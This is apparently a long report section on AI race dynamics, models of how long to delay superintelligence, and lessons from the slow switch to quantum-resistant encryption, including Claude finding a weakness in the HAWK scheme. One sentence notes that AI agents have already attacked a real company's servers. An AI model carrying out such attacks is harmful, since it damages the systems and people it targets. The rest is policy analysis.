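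Competition also uses up some of the benefit of safety research. When Gan made that research more productive, labs went faster, which cancelled between a quarter and a third of the gain. Labs slowed to the pace of the common rule only when they had no reason to race, either because the rule was binding or because every lab published its capability findings immediately, so that none could get ahead. But in practice publication takes time, and foreign rivals would read the findings too.

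### When firms slow down by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful that firms can restrain themselves without a government. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster is possible only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. If the danger of getting ahead is low, both firms race. If it is high, they can keep pace with safety research out of self-interest, and permanent racing is no longer a stable outcome. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

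They give an example of this middle case, in which a firm with a small lead is level with safety. If its rival will race whatever happens, the leader earns 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.345 by racing, so it races. If the rival will also slow down once the two firms are level, the leader does better by waiting, even though the danger is the same in both cases.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it harder to cooperate when they can hide their internal AI models, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Secrecy made the race safer in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's older model. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a cheating rival by racing too, but only if they can see what it is doing. Real companies compete over months and can respond to one another, so transparency probably helps more than the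 older model implies.

The models also differ on whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a greater chance of existential catastrophe doesn't halt one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader's capability creates danger, so the leader has a good reason to slow down, which makes everyone safer until its rival catches up. In Dziuda's model, a firm has much less reason to slow down because the other firms remain dangerous whatever it does. Fear is therefore more likely to stop a race when one developer is clearly ahead than when five are close together.

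### A lead is time that can be spent

A developer that is ahead can slow down for a while and still finish first, so its lead is time it could use for safety work. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China in AI capability, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current gap because much of China's progress depends on America's. Chinese companies use algorithms that Americans discovered and train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. If American developers stopped, Chinese companies would gradually run out of things to copy.

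*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much copying these estimates imply. If a follower is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, about 80% of its initial progress must come from copying the leader. In the simplest version of Gan's formula, the follower closes 41% of the original gap in the first three months, then 28%, 19% and 12% in the next three quarters. A follower that had matched the leader's pace without copying would catch up in six months.

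Measurements of released models roughly agree with the AI Futures Project. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap always between four and fourteen months. Since January 2026, models with downloadable weights, many of the best of which are Chinese, have trailed closed models by the equivalent of four months on average, by Epoch AI's measure. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

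A lead can look much smaller as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. If top scores rose by 5% a year, that gap would equal about six and a half months of progress. The newsletter writer scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so the estimated gap depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the next stronger American one, the next weaker one or a smooth trend. During a takeoff, the most important lead would be between the models that companies use internally, which these comparisons don't measure.

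In Gan's simulation, the risk of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed. If the leader uses its whole lead for a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff while continuing its safety research, the risk falls to 29%. This assumes that the first country to finish the takeoff can end the danger from the other's AI, perhaps by defending against it. If it can't, the leader's caution doesn't reduce the risk from the follower's later, more dangerous models.

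How the leader slows down also matters. With no foreign rival, a ceiling on the hazard rate and a rule that labs use only old models for research both reduce the risk. With a rival racing, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, and the old-model rule raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff. The follower can then catch up just as models become most dangerous, so two countries are running them instead of one.

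A foreign rival also removes most of the benefit of the labs' common rule. At the pace that left a 6% risk without a rival, the rival would overtake the American labs after about 14 months. If the American labs keep safety research at 5% of their computing power, the best steady pace that preserves their lead leaves a 57% risk, and more than half of that comes from the rival.

Two countries that pause together can stop for longer, because the gap between their models stays the same. But their computing power continues to grow, so a country that cheats can advance faster. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly restarted at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. If it restarted after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The other side therefore has to detect cheating sooner as the pause goes on, which takes more inspection. After about 19 months,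 the burden of the necessary inspections outweighs the agreement's value to either country.

That date depends on costs and benefits Gan chose for illustration, and halving the cost of inspection moves it to month 32. It comes sooner if the rivals are more equal. At the start, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up.

### Should careful developers race to stay ahead?

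Some people argue that careful developers should go as fast as they can, because otherwise careless developers will build superintelligence first. They argue that careful developers who stay ahead can stop near the end and use their lead to work on safety. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing between countries, and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes him dismissing hopes for an international safety treaty as "fanciful".

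A lead does allow caution, as the argument says, but racing for one leaves less time for safety research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing raises a careful developer's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, and that its superintelligence is 40 percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's. Racing then raises the chance of a good outcome by 8 points (20% of 40). But if the faster race also lowers each developer's chance of building a safe system by 10 points, racing reduces the chance of a good outcome by 2 points overall.

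The result depends mostly on the 40-point difference between a careful and a careless developer's chance of failure. Bensinger and colleagues would probably put that difference close to zero, because they think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. If a careful developer would fail 95% of the time and a careless one 99%, racing would lower the risk by less than one point, even before counting the lost time.

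Leike is more optimistic. He expects alignment to work if developers check each model before building the next, so on his view it matters much more whether a developer is careful. But checking takes time, and a developer in a close race has little to spare. The argument for racing is most convincing to someone who thinks alignment will probably succeed even in a hurry, because the main question is then who will control the aligned superintelligence. That question is part of Amodei's reason for opposing a full pause.

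Racing may also add less to a lead than it seems, because a follower can copy more from a leader that is further ahead. In the simple version of Gan's formula, a leader that doubled its capability gap could pause for only about 16 months instead of 12. Theft could remove the lead entirely. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from able to protect their models against other governments, so China might obtain superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. It suggests that the United States could have a larger lead at that point if it slowed capability research and rushed to improve security.

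Even a developer that wins the race then has to stop, after years of deciding not to. Stopping would mean giving up its lead when its models were most valuable and its rivals were still catching up. Developers also tend to think of themselves as the careful ones, and if three companies all believe this, the argument for racing applies to all three.

### Can talk of a race start one?

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the long-term effects of AI, warned that describing AI development as a race for strategic advantage could help create one. A race can start even if the claim that prompted it is false. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was getting far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, US intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, but the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

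Talk matters less if AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view to supporters of racing and rejects it, arguing that racing isn't in a country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. If each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other does, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. A government could then cause a race by announcing one, even if neither the technology nor the danger had changed.

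Talk of an AI race can also use up time by delaying regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. It warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind would be worse. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate AI and for the United States and China to work together on safety research.

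Changing the rhetoric would probably affect companies less than it would affect governments. In Gan's model, labs race because arriving early helps them win a commercial prize, and they would have the same incentive even if nobody called it a race.

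## What does waiting cost, and how long is worth waiting?

Delay would do harm even if no rival used the time to catch up. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom points out that superintelligence might save many of them by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Other dangers, such as war and engineered viruses, would also continue.

If superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would mean 62 million more deaths. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Even counting only people alive today, a year's delay would therefore save as many lives as it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by about three-quarters of a point. In Gan's model, a year's pause lowers the risk by 8 points even if safety research is only a quarter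 as productive as he assumes. Most of the disagreement is about longer delays, because the deaths add up while each further year of research tends to remove less risk.

### When to stop waiting

The simplest model of this tradeoff, which Bostrom cites, is by Damon Binder (2021). Humanity faces a background risk of extinction, b, each year until it launches a superintelligence. The launch itself goes wrong with probability P, which starts at P0 and falls at a rate r each year because of safety research. A successful launch ends all the other dangers. If humanity waits t years:

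chance of a good outcome = e^(−bt) × (1 − P0 × e^(−rt))

The first part is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch then goes well. Another year of waiting adds a b × (1 − P) chance that a background catastrophe strikes when a launch would have succeeded, but research during that year lowers the launch risk by r × P. The best time to launch is when these two amounts are equal, which happens when P/(1 − P) = b/r.

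Suppose, for illustration, that the launch risk is 30% today and falls by 10% of its current value each year. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, humanity should launch after about 34 years, when the launch risk has fallen to 1%. The chance of a good outcome is then 96%, compared with 70% for launching today. If the background risk is 1% a year, humanity should launch after about 12 years, at a launch risk of 9%, and the chance of a good outcome is 81%. The table also shows results for slower and faster safety research.

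| Background risk per year | Launch risk falls 2% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Wait 92 years | Wait 34 years | Wait 10 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Wait 12 years | Wait 5.5 years |

If the starting risk were 60% instead of 30%, humanity would still launch superintelligence at the same level of risk. Research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year would take only about seven more years to reach that level.

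### How large is the background risk?

McAleese, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, takes estimates of existential risks other than AI from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, and gave similar figures for climate change and other environmental damage. Natural pandemics, asteroids and volcanoes add very little. Together these risks come to about 0.003% a year. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point, which is about 300 times the yearly risk from these other dangers. If they were the only other dangers, a delay of 1,000 years would add only about three percentage points to the risk.

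New technologies are a bigger concern. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other dangers that people may create this century add up to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. If superintelligence came first, it might protect people from these technologies, so humanity would face one dangerous transition instead of several. McAleese answers that hurrying for this reason would leave less time for alignment research, which could cancel out the benefit. He would rather slow the other dangerous technologies too.

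Ord's estimates for all non-AI risks add up to just under 0.1% a year when spread evenly over a century, which is close to the lower figure in the table. A background risk of 1% a year would mean a 63% chance of catastrophe from causes other than AI within a century, far higher than Ord's estimate. But his estimates are judgments from 2020, and AI that can help novices make viruses may have raised the background risk since then, a danger that a pause would prolong.

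### What is best for people alive today?

Binder's model measures only whether humanity survives. An individual's background risk is far higher than humanity's, because it is mostly the risk of dying of ordinary causes. Bostrom therefore compares launching superintelligence to the heart surgery described earlier. He prefers this to the common Russian roulette comparison because someone who refuses to play is safe, whereas everyone alive today will eventually die without new medicine.

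He first considers a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. Launching then raises life expectancy if (1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

The 97% depends on everyone getting those extra centuries. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would be 33%. One commenter on Bostrom's paper doubts that poor people would get the treatments. If only one person in a hundred got them, average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 54, and the acceptable risk would be about 25%.

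Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while research makes the launch safer. The table shows the best waiting times in the simplest version of his model. The second column, the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile, was calculated for this report from his assumptions.

| Launch risk falls each year by | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk is 5% today | If 20% | If 50% | If 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
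| 0% | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Launching early is best when safety research is either very slow or very fast. In the column for a 50% risk, if research removes 1% of the remaining risk a year, the first year lowers it only to 49.5%, while 2.5% of people die waiting, so the year isn't worth it. If research removes 90% a year, the risk falls to 5% after one year and 1% after 1.7 years, leaving little to gain from waiting longer. The longest waits come at rates in between, when each year lowers the risk enough to be worthwhile but it takes many years to make the risk small.

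People launch early when safety research is fast because the danger is almost gone. They also launch early when research is slow, but at even odds of extinction, because waiting won't improve the odds quickly enough for them.

Bostrom also repeats the calculation with more realistic preferences. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, so most would probably not value 1,400 years 35 times as much as 40. He allows for this, discounts future years by 3% a year, and assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good. These changes partly cancel out. At 10% progress a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 1.1 years for a starting risk of 20%, and falls from 9.4 years to 8.4 for a starting risk of 50%.

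### Are short delays really that deadly?

In Bostrom's model, everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, because people who face that rate live for 40 more years on average. At that rate, about 205 million people would die next year, more than three times the 62 million implied by his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. The model's number is too high because most people alive today are fairly young, so most of their deaths are decades away.

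The difference matters a lot for short waits. The actual death rate is just under 0.8% a year and would rise slowly as today's population aged. If the model used that rate, the best wait for a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year would be about ten years instead of eight months. Launching at a 19% risk would then be a bad bet even for the people Bostrom has in mind, provided research progresses at 10% a year.

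The best launch date also differs from person to person. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone who expects to live ten more years should be willing to wait about four months, while someone who expects to live 70 more should be willing to wait 14 years. Bostrom argues that a society that prioritizes its worst-off members should launch sooner, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and can't wait as long.

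Bostrom rejects the argument that the old have already had a full life and that the young have a stronger claim to reach 70. He relies partly on a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their answers show how much they value their own time, but don't settle how much risk they may impose on a ten-year-old. An 80-year-old may also prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake, but Bostrom thinks such preferences roughly balance out because young people would want an earlier launch for their parents' sake.

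### Could people live longer without superintelligence?

The deaths count against waiting only if superintelligence is the main way to prevent them. Several commenters on Bostrom's paper think medicine could improve without it. One complains that Bostrom models many rates of safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to greatly extend life in the next 20 to 40 years.

Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would matter. In the five-year scenario described earlier, with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause after AGI arrives would rise from 1.3 years to 6.1 if death rates fell at that point to the level he expects from superintelligence. In his simplest model, cutting the death rate by 90% would lengthen the eight-month wait to about 24 years. Knowing that the treatments were coming soon would be enough to justify a longer wait, even before people had them.

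Bostrom replies to the commenters that progress on ageing has been slow and that treatments may be too expensive to reach most of the world. Clinical trials also take years. But he accepts that AI weaker than superintelligence might speed up the research, and he takes this as a reason to pause late, if at all.

The reply is a stronger argument against halting AI now than against slowing it gradually. If developers kept today's models in use and improved them slowly, medical researchers could keep using them. The loss from a year's delay would then be the difference between what superintelligence could cure and what those researchers could cure with weaker models. That difference could still be very large, but it is smaller than the 62 million deaths a year.

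### Do future generations count?

Bostrom's figures leave out everyone who hasn't been born. One commenter on his paper objects that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and would probably have driven humanity extinct. Another, Jan Kulveit, points out that Bostrom's totals also leave out what living people want beyond more years for themselves, such as for their children to be happy and the world to continue.

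A third critic uses the 97% threshold to show what the simple model leaves out. Suppose a treatment would certainly kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. In the model, this is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everybody dies, because each person's odds are the same. Yet most people would find the first deal monstrous. The second is worse in one way, because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

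Bostrom replies that the 97% is only a threshold for whether life expectancy rises, and that he doesn't claim such a risk is acceptable. He also doesn't claim that only existing people's interests matter morally. He thinks that if ethics is complicated, it helps to study one part at a time, as his earlier papers did with future generations. He adds that governments already act as if they care more about current citizens than about everyone who might ever live. His critic answers that governments plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction.

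Giving future people even a little weight makes the worthwhile wait much longer. One reader recalculated Bostrom's table for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. At a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months, and would still expect to live about 1,000 years. People willing to give up half would wait at least 28 years in every case in the table.

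The next table uses the same starting risk and rate of progress throughout. All its figures except the first wait and the 11 years are new calculations from the models above.

| What the decision is meant to protect | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Living people's life expectancy, in Bostrom's model | 8 months | 19% |
| The same, with roughly the actual death rate | 10 years | 7% |
| Living people's life expectancy, less 10% given up for future generations | 11 years | 6% |
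| Humanity's survival, with a 1% yearly background risk | 8 years | 9% |
| Humanity's survival, with a 0.1% yearly background risk | 29 years | 0.9% |
| Humanity's survival, with a 0.003% yearly background risk | 62 years | 0.03% |

Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait decades unless the background risk is much higher than Ord thinks. Whose interests count affects the length of the wait more than most technical disagreements about alignment do. All of these waiting times depend on research removing a tenth of the remaining risk every year, which is doubtful over 62 years.

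### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth accepting for that wealth. The answer depends mostly on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, each doubling of a person's spending adds the same amount of wellbeing. When it is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much a person spends.

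| Gamma | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year | AI makes people infinitely rich at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If wellbeing has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies an extinction risk of only a few percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) similarly finds very little tolerance for extinction risk when gamma is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth. Longer lives justify much more risk than greater wealth does, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value in the way an extra dollar does.

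Jones's most surprising result is that giving future generations more weight can raise the acceptable risk. With gamma at 2 and AI that makes people infinitely rich, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%, as one would expect. But if AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises it from 30% to 91%. This is because future people would live longer too, and there would be more of them, since Jones holds the birth rate fixed.

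This argument for hurrying on behalf of future generations is weaker than it looks, because it compares using AI now with never using it. If people could have the same long lives after a 20-year delay, a long future would lose very little, and even a small reduction in extinction risk would be worth more. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until people can lower the risk, but leaves this out of the calculation. Houlden's extension of *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) adds safety progress during a pause. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that some pause is best under certain assumptions.

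### Would faster progress get the danger over with?

Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. If so, slower growth could prolong that period.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner develop this argument in later work, starting with a world in which the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. If civilisation takes 100 years to pass through a stage with a 0.1% risk each year, the total risk is about 10%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the total is about 5%. If technology stops advancing during that stage, the 0.1% yearly risk continues forever, and humanity has only an even chance of lasting 700 years. They also expect richer societies to give up more consumption for safety, so faster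 growth brings a safer period sooner.

The argument is weaker for step risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the yearly danger grows with the speed of progress raised to some power. If the power is 1, as Gan assumes, speed has no direct effect on total risk. If the power is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. Their example is experiments that are more dangerous to run at the same time than one after another. People who worry about a short takeoff have this kind of danger in mind.

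Another of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples comes even closer to the worry about safety research falling behind. In it, safety policy improves with time, however fast technology advances. If technology advances slowly enough, the total risk stays limited and humanity may survive indefinitely. If it advances too fast for policy to keep up, catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard such cases as exceptions that require serious policy failures. Given how long governments took to write the safety rules described earlier, the exception may describe AI better than the main result does.

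Carl Shulman, quoted in a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, criticised the original model for treating safety policy as one decision that the whole world makes together. Competing AI companies and governments don't decide that way. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the danger will become very low if humanity gets through the next few centuries. According to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*, he examined three arguments for it and found none convincing. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, if the danger never falls far enough, faster growth makes no difference to whether humanity eventually survives.

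Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also concerns speeding up all technology together. If only AI slowed, researchers could still improve vaccines and other defences, though with less help from AI. The newest version of the paper, from December 2025, finds that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may be high. That is a reason to avoid permanent stagnation, but it doesn't imply that the fastest possible takeoff is safest.

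### The risk of waiting forever

The way governments enforce a delay can make it more harmful. Bostrom worries that an exemption for national security would push AI work into the military, where the public would see less of it, or that governments would build a powerful surveillance system to enforce the rules. People who warned of danger might also lose credibility if governments ignored them and no catastrophe followed. A commenter on his paper replies that many of the problems Bostrom lists come from pauses that fail, and that a well-designed pause would avoid them.

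Bostrom also fears that a temporary pause could become permanent. At any given time, the people in charge may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and their successors may then have their own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but sees more danger if a single international body decides when the pause ends.

Suppose a delay lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. Even if never building superintelligence were as bad as extinction, the delay would be worthwhile unless it had more than an 11% chance of becoming permanent. Most people would consider extinction worse, because without superintelligence they and their children could go on living much as they do now, and a later generation could still decide to build it.

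## What do quantum computing and other foreseen threats teach about preparing in time?

A slower arrival of superintelligence lowers the risk only if people use the extra time to prepare. We can guess whether they would by looking at how people used years of warning about other threats. The closest case in computing is the quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers can. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most of the internet, but nobody has built one that large yet.

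### Who has made the comparison?

Several people have compared the threats from quantum computing and AI, mostly in passing. One is the MIT cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai, in an interview that Brien summarises in *AI and Quantum Computers*. She says quantum-resistant encryption now exists for practically every purpose, and that installing it is ultimately an economic question. She is more worried about AI, and would like developers worldwide to limit their computing power, under something like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to "give us time to deal better with the risks".

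In *Will you heed my warnings NOW?*, published in April 2026, the University of Texas computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that quantum computing companies have no plans to slow down to "give cybersecurity time to adapt". As he describes their reasoning, somebody will build the machine anyway, so American companies should do it in the open before Chinese or Russian intelligence does it in secret. They also reason that years of warnings have failed to get people to prepare, so perhaps only a working machine will. Aaronson asked whether this resembled the arguments AI companies have made for racing towards superintelligence, and left the question to his readers.

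The security engineer Alec Muffett (2025) wrote that he wasn't concerned about human-level AI partly because he was "still waiting for the end of the world" from quantum computing. He has a point about forecasts. Schneier (2018), in *Cryptography after the Aliens Land*, remarked that practical quantum computing always seems to be ten years away. But a practical quantum computer doesn't exist yet, so the lack of a disaster is little evidence of what one would do. AI is also much further along. AI agents have already attacked a real company's servers, while Cook (2026), in *Quantum Y2K*, noted in March 2026 that a quantum computer still couldn't factor 21 unless researchers left out steps they already knew it wouldn't need.

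### How a quantum computer would break encryption

Computers that exchange secrets over the internet usually begin with public-key encryption, which lets anyone lock a message that only the recipient can unlock. In RSA, a common version, the lock is a very large number that the recipient makes by multiplying two primes. Anyone who can work out the primes can unlock the message. The number in RSA-2048 has up to 617 digits (Farkas, 2026, *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*). Multiplying the primes takes an instant, but nobody knows how to recover them from the product in a useful amount of time on an ordinary computer.

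In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way to turn factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, we divide each power of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) by 15 and note the remainder. The remainders are 2, 4, 8 and 1, and then the same four again. Since the pattern is four steps long, we take the power halfway through it, 2², which is 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15.

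The method is the same for larger numbers, though they need a little more arithmetic at the end and some starting numbers don't work. The hard part is finding the length of the pattern. For a 617-digit number, the pattern is usually far too long for an ordinary computer to step through, but a quantum computer could find its length without going through every step.

Schneier explains that longer keys wouldn't help much, because doubling the length makes Shor's method only about eight times harder. Encryption that uses one shared secret key, such as the kind that protects a hard drive, is much safer. The best quantum attack known only halves the effective key length, so a 256-bit key would be as strong as a 128-bit key is today.

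The threat also covers digital signatures. Membrey (2026), in *AI and encryption*, points out that the same kind of mathematics lets a browser check that it is connected to the right bank and a phone check that an update came from its maker. Someone who broke it could impersonate the bank or the phone's maker.

An attacker can copy encrypted data now and store it until a quantum computer can read it. Security experts call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How fear of future quantum hacks could expose sensitive data now* (2023) reported that countries were already doing it, though nobody knew how much. Chan's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) repeated the warning in December 2026.

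### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, who cofounded a Canadian institute for quantum computing, devised a simple formula for when to start switching to new encryption. In the version given by the industry newsletter qtonicquantum, X is the number of years that data must stay secret, Y is the number of years needed to switch, and Z is the number of years until a quantum computer large enough to break current encryption exists. If X + Y is greater than Z, some data is already at risk.

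Suppose that at the end of 2026 a hospital has records that must stay secret for 10 years, that it needs 8 years to switch, and that the machine is 12 years away. The hospital is six years late, because 10 + 8 is 6 more than 12. Records it sends before the end of 2028 are safe, because ten years will pass before the machine arrives at the end of 2038. Records it sends between then and the end of 2034, when it finishes switching, are exposed if anyone copies them. To protect everything, the hospital would have needed to start by the end of 2020.

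Switching late still helps, because each year the hospital cuts from the time the switch takes protects another year of records. Signatures are less urgent in this example, because most need to work only when someone checks them. For these, X is close to 0, and the hospital has four years to spare.

The answer depends heavily on Z. Some of the hardware experts Aaronson trusts told him that a machine able to break today's encryption ought to be possible by around 2029. If they are right, Z is about 3, and even the hospital's signatures will become insecure before the hospital finishes switching.

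### Thirty years of warning

The first official replacements came thirty years after Shor's discovery, and the switch will take years more.

| Year | What happened, or is due to happen |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Shor publishes his algorithm |
| 1996 | Shor shows that reliable quantum computers are possible in principle |
| 2009 | Bitcoin launches with signatures that Shor's algorithm would break |
| 2016 | The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks cryptographers to propose replacements |
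| 2022 | NIST chooses four winners, and researchers break two other candidates |
| 2024 | NIST publishes its first three standards |
| 2029 | Google and Cloudflare aim to be ready |
| 2030 | NIST's date for phasing out vulnerable encryption |
| 2035 | NIST's date for disallowing it |

TechRadar's *Quantum Q-Day could disrupt the world even sooner than AGI* reports that Google and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, recently brought their target dates forward to 2029 from the government's dates of 2030 and 2035.

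Craig Gidney, a Google researcher, complained in a comment under Aaronson's post that companies were still releasing products with vulnerable encryption in 2026. He expects people to look back on this as "a massive societal blunder". But he concedes that each decision was understandable, because quantum-safe standards didn't exist until 2024 and the safer methods cost more.

Part of the delay was useful. In 2022, NIST shortlisted a scheme called SIKE as a late-stage candidate. Within about a month, researchers at KU Leuven found a way to break it in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary computer. If governments had rushed to install SIKE, they would have replaced a weakness that only a future quantum computer could exploit with one that almost anybody could exploit.

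Other delays were harder to excuse. On the cr.yp.to blog (2025), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein mocks organisations that form a committee to devise a plan to make an inventory, "with a target date after I retire". He argues that switching to quantum-resistant encryption can't be that difficult if it already works for millions of users. OpenSSH, a popular tool for controlling computers remotely, made it the default in 2022, two years before NIST published any standard for it.

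While organisations waited, researchers kept reducing the number of qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits) that a quantum computer would need to break widely used encryption.

| Date of estimate | Qubits needed to break RSA-2048 |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 billion |
| 2019 | 20 million |
| 2025 | Under 1 million, in less than a week |
| October 2026 | 22,593 "cat qubits", in three days |

The first three figures are from Membrey, whose company sells quantum-resistant connections. Gidney made the 2025 estimate. The newest is from the company Alice & Bob, as reported in Ivezic (2026), *Alice & Bob*. It isn't directly comparable with the others because it is for cat qubits, a special design that suppresses one kind of error. Some estimates are also optimistic about manufacturing. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Gidney's figure assumes a chip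 with no defective qubits.

The best machines with low enough error rates still have only hundreds of qubits. But the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA encryption fell a thousandfold between 2012 and 2025 because of better methods, and would have fallen even if nobody had improved the hardware. Someone who tracked only the size of the machines would have missed most of the progress. Judging AI progress only by the number of chips would similarly miss improvements in methods.

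Experts disagree about the date almost as widely as they do about superintelligence. In 2018 Schneier expected the engineering to take decades, and in 2023 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists still called the machine "likely decades away". A 2026 survey that Membrey cites put the chance of one within ten years at 28% to 49%, the highest in the survey's history. Leonid Levin, a prominent computer scientist, told Aaronson in April 2026 that he still considers quantum computing a complete hoax.

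People who doubt a threat can still support preparing for it. Cook doubts that quantum computers will become practical, but thinks everyone should prepare because the financial system could collapse if they did. This is easy to accept when preparing means replacing software, even at a cost of billions of dollars. A sceptic about superintelligence has much more to lose from a slowdown, which would delay useful products and medical research to avoid a danger they don't expect.

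### AI starts breaking codes

In 2026 AI began to affect both the old encryption and its replacements. Several of the replacements rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker typically has to find the grid point nearest to a given location to break them, which is extremely hard in that many dimensions.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview had found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was still evaluating. The resulting attack halved HAWK's effective key size. For a 128-bit key, that would cut the attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, calls the discovery good news because it shows that the evaluation worked.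 Wetmore writes for a company that sells encryption products, but the argument is sound, because the same discovery would have done far more damage after banks had spent years installing HAWK.

On 30 November Anthropic published a broader result, a quantum attack on the kind of lattice that NIST's main standards use. At the key sizes people use, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes an MIT cryptographer as saying the attack would take quantum computers "larger than the Earth".

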